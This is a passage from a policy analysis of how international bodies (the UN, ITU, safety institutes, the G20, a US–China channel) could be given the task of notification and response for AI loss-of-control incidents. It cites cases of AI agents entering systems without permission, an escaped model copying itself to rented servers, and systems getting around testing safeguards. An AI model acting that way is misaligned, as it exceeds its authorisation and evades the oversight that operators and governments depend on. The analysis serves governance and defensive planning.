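| 66 | The company sends a one-page report to P's government and the Office. | 2, 3 |
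| 68 | The Office warns Q and R. Q confirms, but R's first contact does not answer. | 4 |
| 69 | The duty officer reaches R's second contact by telephone. | 4 |
| 72 | Q discovers that the agent went on from the supplier's network to a clinic in S. The Office telephones S's cyber-emergency team. | 6 |
| 75 | R orders the cloud company to suspend the server, and the copy stops. | R's own law |
| 80 | P accepts the case in writing. | 6 |

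Most of the delay comes before anyone knows about the incident, so the duty to check records matters more than the Office's response time. Only the nine hours between the company's report and stopping the copy depend on the Office. Australia heard of the Medicare breach only after 83 days. Under clause 3, the limit would have been about four days in all, provided the check had caught the intrusion.

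The outcome also depends on R having a law that lets it suspend a server. Without one, the Office could only call a meeting. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, see value in comprehensive emergency response protocols for such cases. A notification office does not replace those protocols. P could also weaken the system by citing national security to forbid its companies from reporting abroad. The Office would then have to rely on Q's supplier noticing the intrusion.

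### How sensitive the trigger should be

Clause 2 was the hardest to draft. Because there is no agreed way to calculate the risk, the trigger has to rely on observable events, many of which will be harmless. According to Mengesha, false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed signals let harm build up undetected.

Suppose that companies record 10,000 unusual events a year, that 20 of these would seriously harm another country unless someone warned it, and that an analyst needs six hours to examine each report. The table compares three triggers. The loose one catches 95% of the serious events and 30% of the harmless ones. The middle one, clause 2, catches 80% of the serious events and 2% of the harmless ones. The strict one catches 10% of the serious events and none of the harmless ones.

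| Trigger | Serious events reported | Harmless events reported | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any departure from instructions | 19 | 2,994 | 18,078 |
| Clause 2 | 16 | 200 | 1,296 |
| Deaths or $1 billion of damage | 2 | 0 | 12 |

The strict trigger is nearly useless for warnings, since both reports would arrive after the harm. The loose trigger would work best if the analysts could examine every report. But if each of the ten works 1,500 hours a year, they can examine only 2,500 reports, or about 83% of them. Taking the reports in order of arrival, they would reach about 16 of the 19 serious events, which is no better than clause 2 and takes more than 11 times the work.

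Quick screening would help. If an analyst spends half an hour on each report under the loose trigger, and screening keeps 90% of the serious events and 10% of the harmless ones, the Office catches 17 serious events in about 3,400 hours. Catching one more serious event a year could easily justify the extra work if that event might be a catastrophe. But if companies run ten times as many agents and everything else grows in proportion, screening alone would take more than the 15,000 hours the analysts have. Clause 2 would take about 13,000 hours, which would still fit.

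These numbers are invented, but a few hundred reports a year is plausible, given that OpenAI alone says it has notified more than 100 organisations. The result depends heavily on the share of harmless events that clause 2 catches, which depends on the clause's wording. If "without permission" included agents that opened an unprotected file on a public website, that share might rise from 2% to 20%. The Office would then receive about 2,000 reports in its first year and have little room for growth. Companies could instead send monthly counts of such minor cases, with no deadline and no individual review, to give members some evidence when they review the trigger after a year.

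## Which bodies could be given the loss-of-control mandate

The draft mandate did not settle who would run the Office. States could give the job to an existing body or found a new one. The choice matters because the body would need contact with governments to warn them and access to models to assess them.

| Candidate | Present mandate | Technical skill | Access to developers | US and China | Able to act within days |
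|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Threats to international peace | None of its own | Could order states to provide it | Both, with vetoes | Yes, if nobody vetoes |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Assessing evidence; discussion | High on the panel | None | Experts from both on the panel | No |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Telecommunications and technical standards | High on networks, low on frontier models | Little | Both | Not for AI |
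| Network of AI safety institutes | Measuring and evaluating models | High | Voluntary | US only | Some members could |
| OECD and G7 reporting process | Voluntary principles and reports | Moderate | Companies report on themselves | US only | No |
| US–China incident channel | Warnings between the two governments | Not announced | Through each government | Both, and nobody else | Intended to |
| New institution | Whatever its founders agree | It would have to recruit | Whatever its founders agree | Doubtful | If its founders pay for it |

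The existing bodies that include both leading AI states have few experts on frontier models, apart from the scientific panel, which has no access to AI laboratories. The bodies with the best contacts among developers do not include China.

### Three parts of the United Nations

The Security Council is the only candidate that can give governments binding orders. Its members must keep a representative in New York at all times so that it can meet at short notice, and it condemned the attacks of 11 September 2001 the next day. In 1991 it made Iraq admit weapons inspectors, so in principle it could make a government open an AI laboratory to inspection. But the United States or China would veto any such order against itself. The UN Charter allows this because a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it imposes binding measures.

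A former OECD official argued in IPS Journal that the UN Security Council should take up stronger proposals on AI. Critics can point to the Council's September meeting, where the United States rejected global governance of AI. The Council is therefore most useful as a last resort, in an emergency that frightens all five permanent members. Somebody else would have to alert it, perhaps through the Secretary-General, who may bring any threat to the peace to its attention.

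The UN's scientific panel has the expertise that the Council lacks. Its brief on AI agents took about two months, which is fast for a scientific assessment but far too slow for a warning. When states review the panel in 2027 or 2028, they could require it to assess each serious incident within a set time. Some of its supporters want to give it more powers, but governments may stop trusting a scientific panel that also investigates them or their companies. The United States has already voted against appointing the panel's members.

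The Global Dialogue cannot handle emergencies because it meets once a year. However, every UN member can attend, so it could be a forum for holding the Office to account. A state that was warned late could demand an explanation there, in front of other governments.

The ITU has 194 member states, including the United States and China, and it already helps governments set up national cyber-emergency teams. From 2008 it also worked with IMPACT, a partnership based in Malaysia whose response centre offered governments early warnings of cyber threats. Passing on a warning about an escaped model would be similar, and the staff relaying it would not have to understand the model.

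The ITU appeals most to governments that want a forum where every state has a vote. The United States and its allies have long resisted giving it more power. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, 89 states signed new telecommunications rules, but the United States and more than 50 others did not, partly because they feared the rules would extend to the internet. The ITU's policy-setting conference meets every four years, and the latest was scheduled for November 2026, so a formal change to the ITU's mandate might have to wait until 2030.

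### The safety institutes and the OECD

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together the national institutes that test frontier models. In 2024 the UK government announced that members would also share information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". A notification role would therefore build on what members have already agreed to do.

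The network's weakness is that its members depend on developers' goodwill. Reports in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute raised concerns about the country's cooperative approach, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. Britain's institute is among the best-funded, while its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The American institute may therefore be among the less able to examine frontier laboratories quickly, even though the United States has the most of them.

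Governments would also have to connect the institutes to national emergency systems. After the Medicare breach, Australia's institute heard nothing for nine days. Otherwise, the institutes could warn each other internationally and still not reach anyone who can disconnect a server.

The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, through the Hiroshima process. Since 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' own accounts of how they follow it. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD has also worked on a common format for reports of AI incidents, so it could write the form that companies send to the Office. But it has no staff on call to receive urgent reports, and China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7.

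Governments also want the Hiroshima process to deal with other problems. The Norwegian government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process* acknowledges companies' complaint that differing national rules burden them, which is a good argument for a common form. But it also warns at length about criminals who use AI for fraud. Loss of control would have to compete with such everyday harms for members' attention.

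### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two governments had already held a first dialogue on AI that month as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

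Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the US-China channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the next talks as due and noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

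It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But that was a conversation between leaders about weapons, and neither government appears to have reported a separate round on incidents by early December. The written statements released after the meeting do not mention the military agreement either, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

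Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about which incidents the channel would be used to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says a likely trigger is an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A Chinese version of the Medicare breach would produce a warning under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's.

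Triolo adds that each government would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The United States has no such federal requirement. If a Californian company did not report an incident, the American official on the line would have nothing to tell the Chinese official.

The best argument for the channel is that it connects the two governments whose companies matter most. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. But he also sees talks as a way for each government to understand the risks and build some confidence in the other. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

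In February 2023, however, China declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A channel is of little use in a crisis unless both sides have promised to answer it. The US-China channel also leaves out everyone else, unless one of the two governments chooses to pass a warning on.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Support for a new institution is strongest among countries with few frontier laboratories. On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a statement that other leaders can sign (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories mention AI systems that have recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems. They make three demands and insist that AI must remain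 under human direction.

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and become more transparent, which includes sharing reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
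3. UN member states should "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution". It should be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third demand does not require anyone to found a new institution. The sponsors prefer a process open to all UN members to one limited to rich countries, and want it to build on what exists. The text otherwise leaves the form open, so the institution could be a new treaty organisation with inspectors, a small secretariat, or an extra department of an existing agency. António Guterres welcomed the initiative in almost the same words, and Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the initiative neither sets thresholds nor creates a global testing regime.

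The power to "enable verification" is also weaker than it may sound. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a body that would "verify compliance", but an institution could enable verification by keeping a list of approved evaluators, without inspecting any laboratory itself. The power to convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold is the most promising, because it would operate before any accident. But the signatories did not say who would measure the capability and announce that a model had crossed the threshold.

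The institution's three powers also do not include incident notification. The signatories mention incident reports in their second demand, which is addressed to governments and regional organisations. If states followed the text closely, they might create an institution that sets standards but still have no common recipient for incident reports.

#### Who signed and who did not

The first list has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Heads of state or government signed for Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Finland has two names on the list because its president and prime minister both signed.

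According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent. The absence of the first two matters most because they hold most of the computing power for frontier models. The signatories can still influence what companies do in their markets, especially through the EU, but they host few of the laboratories they want to control.

Two months later, the Call had not led to negotiations on an institution. Six countries are known to have signed November's Paris Call, and all of them except France had also signed the earlier Call. But the Paris text did not create an institution either, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA found it toothless.

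The main opponent is the American government. Three weeks before Stubb and Støre launched the Call, a White House official said that Washington would press G20 countries not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint. He may have meant national rules, which would be compatible with requiring American companies to report incidents at home. But his remarks don't suggest that he would let an international body inspect those companies.

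China has backed a different new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the two countries are moving further apart on AI. Washington seems very unlikely to send warnings about American models to an organisation that Beijing promoted. Founders of a third institution would have to persuade both governments, and each is wary of the other's forums.

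### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain did not sign the Call, but Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it formed small working groups to agree on principles that each country then put into practice (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026)).

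On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee what the agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, should contain. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
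- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute was to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. He was responding partly to a letter in which the institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

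The Manchester summit is scheduled for 27 and 28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*), which Burnham said would be too late to agree on safeguards. Politico reported that British officials expected no separate session on AI in Miami and planned to promote the four principles there in private, with detailed talks to follow in 2027. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises Politico's report, some in the British government want to start with standards that AI companies could largely police themselves and seek a formal global agreement later. The United States, China or both would probably resist such an agreement.

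Critics in Britain think the plan is underdeveloped. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said that the four principles needed a lot of work. A Labour MP complained that neither the Chinese nor the US government knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Andrew Strait, a former head of societal resilience at the AI Security Institute, said that complete standards would take years to develop.

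The G20 has two advantages. The United States and China both belong, and its leaders have created a body without a treaty before. In April 2009, under Britain's last presidency, they turned a small forum of financial officials into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a stronger mandate. They could set up a notification desk in the same way. Burnham's second guardrail already calls for quick incident reports, and naming someone to receive them would be a modest addition. But the desk would be a new AI body, and the United States has asked the G20 not to create one.

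### Dividing the work among three owners

Since no candidate can do everything well, states might divide the mandate.

| Candidate | Function it could take | What it would need first |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Response and sanctions, as a last resort | An alarm from someone else, and no veto |
| Scientific panel | Risk assessment | A duty to assess serious incidents |
| Global Dialogue | None, but it could hold the others to account | A rule that they must answer questions there |
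| ITU | Incident notification | A mandate on AI, and Washington's trust |
| Network of institutes | Risk assessment; help with verification and investigation | Access that companies cannot withdraw, and staff on call |
| OECD and G7 | Standard-setting, starting with a common report form | Agreement from countries outside both groups |
| US–China channel | Notification between the two countries | A threshold, staff and domestic reporting laws |
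| New institution | Any of the seven | Agreement on its powers, and money |

Suppose the ITU receives notifications, the network of institutes assesses them, and governments respond on their own territory, with the Security Council in reserve. An escaped model is then found on rented servers in three countries, and the ITU warns all three within two hours. The institutes say they cannot judge the danger without the company's records. The governments decide to wait for the institutes' assessment, so the model keeps running even though each body has done its job.

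Dividing the mandate has created a new gap, because no one has to decide what to do while the danger is uncertain. Some cases could also be missed when one body hands them over to another.

States could prevent most of this with two rules. First, the desk would keep each case until a government accepted it in writing, as in the draft mandate. Second, if the institutes had not answered within, say, 12 hours, everyone would treat the case as serious. The second rule would sometimes lead to the shutdown of a harmless server, but in an emergency that usually does less harm than leaving a dangerous one running.

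Neither rule would solve the problem of unequal membership. China belongs to the ITU but not to the network of institutes, so Chinese officials would receive the warning with an assessment by foreign experts in which China had no part. They might reasonably suspect that a rival was trying to make them switch off their machines. The UN panel has Chinese and American experts and might be more credible in Beijing, but it is not set up to answer within 12 hours.

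Giving the whole mandate to one body would avoid handovers between bodies. But that body would be harder to set up, because a government that objected to any one of its functions would have a reason to oppose the whole body. If states split the mandate, they could start with notification and negotiate inspections later.

### If the United States and China stay outside

One view is that none of these arrangements is worth much without the two leading states, the United States and China. Most of the companies that could lose control of a frontier model are in these two countries. An international office could not inspect those companies' laboratories or stop a model on their machines without the host government's consent. Politico reports that Burnham will need both countries' approval. A body without them might do harm if governments mistook it for protection and stopped pressing Washington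 and Beijing.

People who favour a smaller start reply that some functions do not depend on the host state. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that Britain would need something like a "coalition of the willing". Another said that success would be a huge victory for middle powers.

This reply is largely convincing for notification. An escaped model leaves traces on the computers it breaks into and the servers it rents, many of which are in other countries. Hugging Face, for example, detected July's attack itself. A victim or a cloud company in a member state could report directly to the Office, which could then warn the other members. Member states could also require foreign AI companies to report incidents as a condition of operating in their markets. And a company that wanted to warn a foreign government would at least know whom to contact. But this system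 would still miss an escape that stayed inside the United States or China until it was too late.

The reply is weaker for assessment. Experts outside the United States can test models on sale, study published evidence and examine the traces a model left on a victim's computers. The British institute has shown that a foreign government can also test models before release when the company cooperates. But Anthropic's reported refusal shows how easily that access can end. The models that matter most for loss of control may also be those a company has not yet offered to anyone.

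Partial membership offers very little for verification, since the members would mostly be inspecting each other. Its value for response is somewhere in between. Members could switch off copies of a model on their own territory and warn operators of vulnerable systems, but the original would remain wherever its developer kept it. If the American and Chinese governments got their channel working, one of them might know about the original well before the coalition did. Both could make the small commitment to copy their warnings to the Office without joining the coalition.

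## Can narrow mandates close the gaps without a central agency?

A government could welcome the draft Office and still doubt that a series of such assignments would add up to a working system. The case for proceeding this way depends on four premises:

- People can identify the gaps in advance. Otherwise each new mandate deals only with the last surprise.
- Filling one gap does not open others.
- The owner of a task can succeed without authority over other bodies.
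- States will grant a narrow mandate more readily than a broad one. If they won't, the other premises hardly matter.

### The case for a central body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked at how central and scattered institutions had fared in other fields. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements deal with the environment.

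A central body can be powerful enough to influence other treaties. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. A central body can also save money, since poor countries cannot send delegates to every forum, and separate bodies must each hire scarce experts in machine learning. It may also make it harder for powerful states to choose whichever forum suits them. When a UN trade body took up intellectual property, developed states pushed the subject towards another organisation and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries.

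Cihon and colleagues have serious reservations about a central agency, which carry some weight because all three had joined a call for specialised central agencies a year earlier. An agency could take years to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. Lobbyists would need to capture only one body, and its public failure could discredit better proposals. If states lock in a bad design, the result could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". The obstacle may also be geopolitical, and a new structure would not remove that. The WTO and the World Bank had American support, and may merely have given American power an institutional form.

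The Carnegie Endowment prefers a regime complex with no institution in charge, but cites cyberspace governance as a warning of how far rivalry can fragment such a system. To prevent this, it wants countries to negotiate shared principles at the start. In March 2024, less than a year after OpenAI's founders proposed an IAEA equivalent for superintelligence, Carnegie judged that the search for a single institution had faded. Finland and Norway have since revived that search with their Call.

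The two positions are closer than they look. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that a central body might cover only a few linked issues, such as the most dangerous uses of AI, and the Carnegie Endowment accepts that some functions may need entirely new institutions.

### Identifying gaps in advance

In 2020 Cihon and colleagues named two AI problems that international law did not clearly cover: AI-enabled cyberwarfare, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Both were reasonable choices, but officials who had drafted narrow mandates from that list would have missed the Medicare breach, because it began as research into medical spending.

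Defining mandates by effects could have avoided the mistake. The draft Office acts when a system enters someone else's computers without permission, whether the system was hacking, shopping or doing research. The list of functions also changes more slowly than the technology, because after any accident somebody will have to warn the victims and find out what happened.

Narrow mandates would still miss a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems, because no single event would trigger them. A central body would also have to notice the handover, though it might then find it easier to act. Cihon and colleagues think that forecasting is more useful inside an institution with authority over the whole field. But they also cite the International Labour Organization's difficulty in reforming itself in the 1990s as a sign that established institutions adapt slowly.

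Another option is to appoint a permanent reviewer to look for gaps. Cihon and colleagues suggest that the OECD's AI observatory or the board of UN agency heads could regularly review existing bodies' performance. A reviewer needs no authority to publish a list of neglected tasks, but the list changes nothing if no body volunteers for them. A reviewer with the power to assign a task to an unwilling body would be a central authority. Narrow mandates can therefore close the gaps without a central agency only if states respond to the list.

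### New borders

A group of n bodies has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so seven bodies have 21 borders and eight have 28. Most of these borders are harmless; the Office would have little to settle with UNESCO, for example. A border matters if cases have to cross it, or if the bodies on both sides can give orders to the same company.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how much a border between mandates can matter. Under this treaty, industry replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, often with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. The treaty encouraged the use of HFCs while climate negotiators were trying to cut emissions. Cihon and colleagues present this as a failure of fragmented governance.

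In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol ended the conflict by amending their own treaty to phase down HFCs, without an order from any higher authority. This supports the case for narrow mandates, because it shows that a body with a narrow mandate can correct the harm it does outside its field. But the correction came almost three decades after the treaty, which would be far too slow for AI.

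Cases can also get lost in handovers to and from a new body. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 incidents a year need action abroad and 80 of them now reach someone who can act. States create a body to cover the other 20 and route all 100 through it. If this adds one handover that loses 5% of cases, 95 get through. If it adds three handovers that each lose 10%, only about 73 get through (100 × 0.9³), fewer than the 80 that did without the new body. This risk exists wherever a new office sits between people who already talk to each other.

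States can avoid most of this loss by placing the new body beside the existing route. The draft mandate requires simultaneous reports, so a mistake at the Office does not stop the national report. Merging organisations often leaves the same divisions between departments. Australia's nine-day delay in passing on OpenAI's email happened entirely inside one government.

Whether the second premise holds therefore depends on how the body is designed. The premise is fairly safe to assume for a body that receives copies of information, but much less safe for one that must give permission before others can act.

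### Owners without authority

Weak coordinators have a poor record. The governing bodies of overlapping environmental treaties do not have to defer to the UN Environment Programme, and Cihon and colleagues blame this for disputes over jurisdiction and contradictory policies. The UN's Internet Governance Forum discusses problems that span several fields, but has no mandate even to consolidate principles. A G20 coordinating committee for AI, one of the proposals that *International AI Institutions* covers, could easily be just as ineffective.

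The Financial Action Task Force has done much better because of pressure from the G7 and the banks. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council eventually accepted its standards.

Expertise can partly replace such pressure. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and locked British hospitals out of patient records. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) say Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre was able to coordinate the response because of its technical reputation. Still, some hospital trusts shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them early enough, and the infection stopped spreading only after an independent researcher bought a particular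 web address.

WannaCry led to little change internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues say this was because no institution had jurisdiction or procedures ready for use. A targeted mandate could give an institution both for responding to an escaped AI model. WannaCry is a closer precedent for this than most, since it was also software that spread across borders.

These cases suggest that success depends on whether the task requires anyone else to obey. The UN Environment Programme could not make other bodies' rules consistent without power over those bodies, whereas an office that passes on warnings needs only a telephone number and someone willing to answer it. The premise that narrow mandates can work without a central agency is sound for notification, for much of risk assessment, and for investigations to which the company or its government consents. It is weakest for response, because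 the body responsible may know which server to switch off but be unable to make anyone do it.

### What states will agree to

States usually have to choose between a treaty with many members and one with strict rules. Negotiators put few legal obligations in the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left. A narrow agreement may let a reluctant power accept one part of a package that it would reject as a whole.

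Smaller negotiations can also be quicker. According to figures that Cihon and colleagues cite, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26% in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38% in the round of trade talks that began in 1986. The later round also covered more subjects, so the comparison cannot show whether the number of countries or the number of subjects caused the delay. A narrow mandate that needs the consent of every UN member might still take years.

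One objection is that a narrow mandate leaves governments nothing to trade. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. A treaty with only the first promise would have been narrower, but states would probably have been less willing to accept it. Inspection of AI laboratories has the same problem, because the host country bears most of the burden and other countries get much of the benefit. Notification is easier because every participant receives warnings in exchange for giving them.

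Governments may also doubt that a narrow mandate will stay narrow. The Financial Action Task Force started with money laundering and later took on the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Because of that history, a government that dislikes international regulation could object to an AI office with 24 staff almost as strongly as to one with 2,000.

The most serious difficulty is that the two leading powers may refuse both kinds of mandate. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. These are strong reasons to expect no agreement on verification. They apply much less to notification, which requires neither treaty limits on the industry nor access to a model. Wilkinson and colleagues also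 think limited coordination is possible in narrow domains, and the Carnegie Endowment expects early warning and crisis preparation to be easier to agree on than other security measures.

Events in 2026 fit this distinction reasonably well. The American government asked the G20 not to create new AI bodies, but it agreed with China on a channel for reporting incidents. It thus accepted a narrow task without accepting an institution to perform it. This is modest evidence for the premise, because the channel is a single bilateral promise with no announced staff or threshold.

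### Whether only a crisis will do

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better designs can break the deadlock. In March 2026 they argued that rapid progress may become possible only when inaction costs governments and companies too much to ignore. They compared the financial crisis of 2007–08, WannaCry and COVID-19, and concluded that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules under four conditions:

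- it harms all the major powers about equally;
- its cause is clear;
- the experts involved already have recognised authority;
- institutions exist that can coordinate the response.

The financial crisis met all four. COVID-19 had a contested origin, and governments blamed each other.

A loss of control over an AI model might well resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crisis. The model would come from one country's laboratory and could do most of its damage elsewhere. The company that built it would hold much of the evidence, and foreign governments might suspect sabotage. A large AI disaster could therefore leave states less willing to cooperate.

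The theory that a crisis is necessary is also hard to test. The attack on Hugging Face came four months after the paper appeared, and no binding international rule followed. The theory's defenders can reply that the damage was too small to count, and they can say the same after every incident unless they specify beforehand how large a crisis must be. The asteroid warning network remains a counterexample to the strongest version of the theory.

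Even so, the argument gives states a reason to create narrow mandates now. Wilkinson and colleagues find that crises mostly strengthen institutions that already exist. They want governments to give the AI safety institutes formal crisis duties and to draft agreements that are ready to sign when the opportunity comes. American officials drafted an amendment on HFCs years before other governments were ready for it. Similarly, states could quickly expand a small notification office after an accident, but they would not have time to found one during the emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best, and it does not help with strict loss of control.

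### When a narrow mandate becomes a central authority

*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) called for a treaty organisation with sweeping powers and a single purpose, preventing global catastrophe. Bayer left out human rights and other values on which governments disagree, and compared a runaway AI to an alien invasion that would unite them. Bayer argued that because the danger seems remote, governments would feel they were giving up little by compromising. But they could equally see little point in compromising to prevent a catastrophe they don't expect.

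The organisation would control application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses an AI model. Providers of the most capable models would register their APIs and sign a contract on basic standards. In this version, member states could still handle enforcement themselves.

In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer (2026) developed the plan further. The new organisation could remove a company from the register and revoke its access keys, and a rapid-response unit could meet within hours. States could veto the organisation's founding standards but not its technical enforcement. Bayer insists that the organisation would not be a single global regulator.

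The Strategic Foresight Group presented a similar idea, a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, in Geneva in July 2026. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), it would include an exchange for reports of incidents and near misses, an insurance facility, and a "two-key" rule. Under this rule, both the developers and an independent overseer would have to approve the most dangerous scientific models before release.

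Neither the number of risks nor the size of the staff determines whether such a body is central. The World Health Organization employs thousands of people and cannot order a health ministry to close an airport. A panel of five judges with the final say in disputes between the EU AI Office and other regulators would be a central authority with almost no staff. What matters is authority over other institutions, which means that a body can do at least one of three things:

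- order another institution to act, or forbid it to;
- set aside another institution's decision;
- decide which institution handles a case, even against that institution's will.

An international inspectorate could have the power to examine every frontier laboratory in the world without being a central agency, provided that national regulators could carry out their own inspections and reach their own conclusions.

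| Body | Power over developers | Power over other institutions | Central? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft notification Office | Can question companies | None | No |
| Bayer's organisation, 2025 | Sets conditions for access | Little, if member states enforce them | No |
| Bayer's organisation, 2026 | Can cut off access | Can override a state that has approved a model | Yes, for access |
| Panel that settles disputes between regulators | None | Its rulings bind them | Yes |

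Bayer's organisation seems to have moved from one version to the other, although its subject remained just as narrow. It would still be only partly central, because regions could set stricter rules. The two-key rule could either centralise authority or leave it dispersed. Authority would remain dispersed if each country chose its own overseer. If one world body held the second key and its approval obliged every country to admit the model, national regulators would lose the power to catch that body's mistakes.

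If companies could reach customers only through one register, whoever ran it might control other regulators in practice, even without formal power over them. Bayer recognises that powerful states or leading AI companies could capture the organisation, and proposes rotating seats, rights of appeal and published decisions. The plan also does not cover laboratories testing models on their own machines, where loss of control is most worrying, because these tests do not need a registered API. Bayer acknowledges that closed systems are a limit of the scheme. The attack on Hugging Face began in such a test. Even a central authority can therefore leave a gap if its powers do not cover internal testing.

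### How to tell who is right

Narrow mandates should be enough where one body can do useful work even if others do nothing, as with warnings, published risk assessments and many investigations. The case for central authority is strongest where the most permissive regulator can undo everyone else's caution. If nine countries forbid a dangerous training run and a tenth allows it, the model can still be built. A common limit on training therefore needs either an authority that can overrule the tenth country or an agreement among all the countries able to host the run. So few countries can host one today that an agreement between the United States and China might achieve most of what a central agency could. If computing power spread to 30 countries, an agreement between those two would cover much less, and the case for an agency would be stronger.

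Cihon and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict each other, try to complement each other, and fill gaps without being told to. Researchers could survey officials, trace which bodies cite each other, and use software to compare their documents. These methods would be better at finding conflicting rules than at finding warnings that get lost between bodies. A joint exercise would test for lost warnings more directly.

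| What to watch | Result that favours narrow mandates | Result that favours a central authority |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of incident | An existing body takes it on within months | Each body says it belongs to another |
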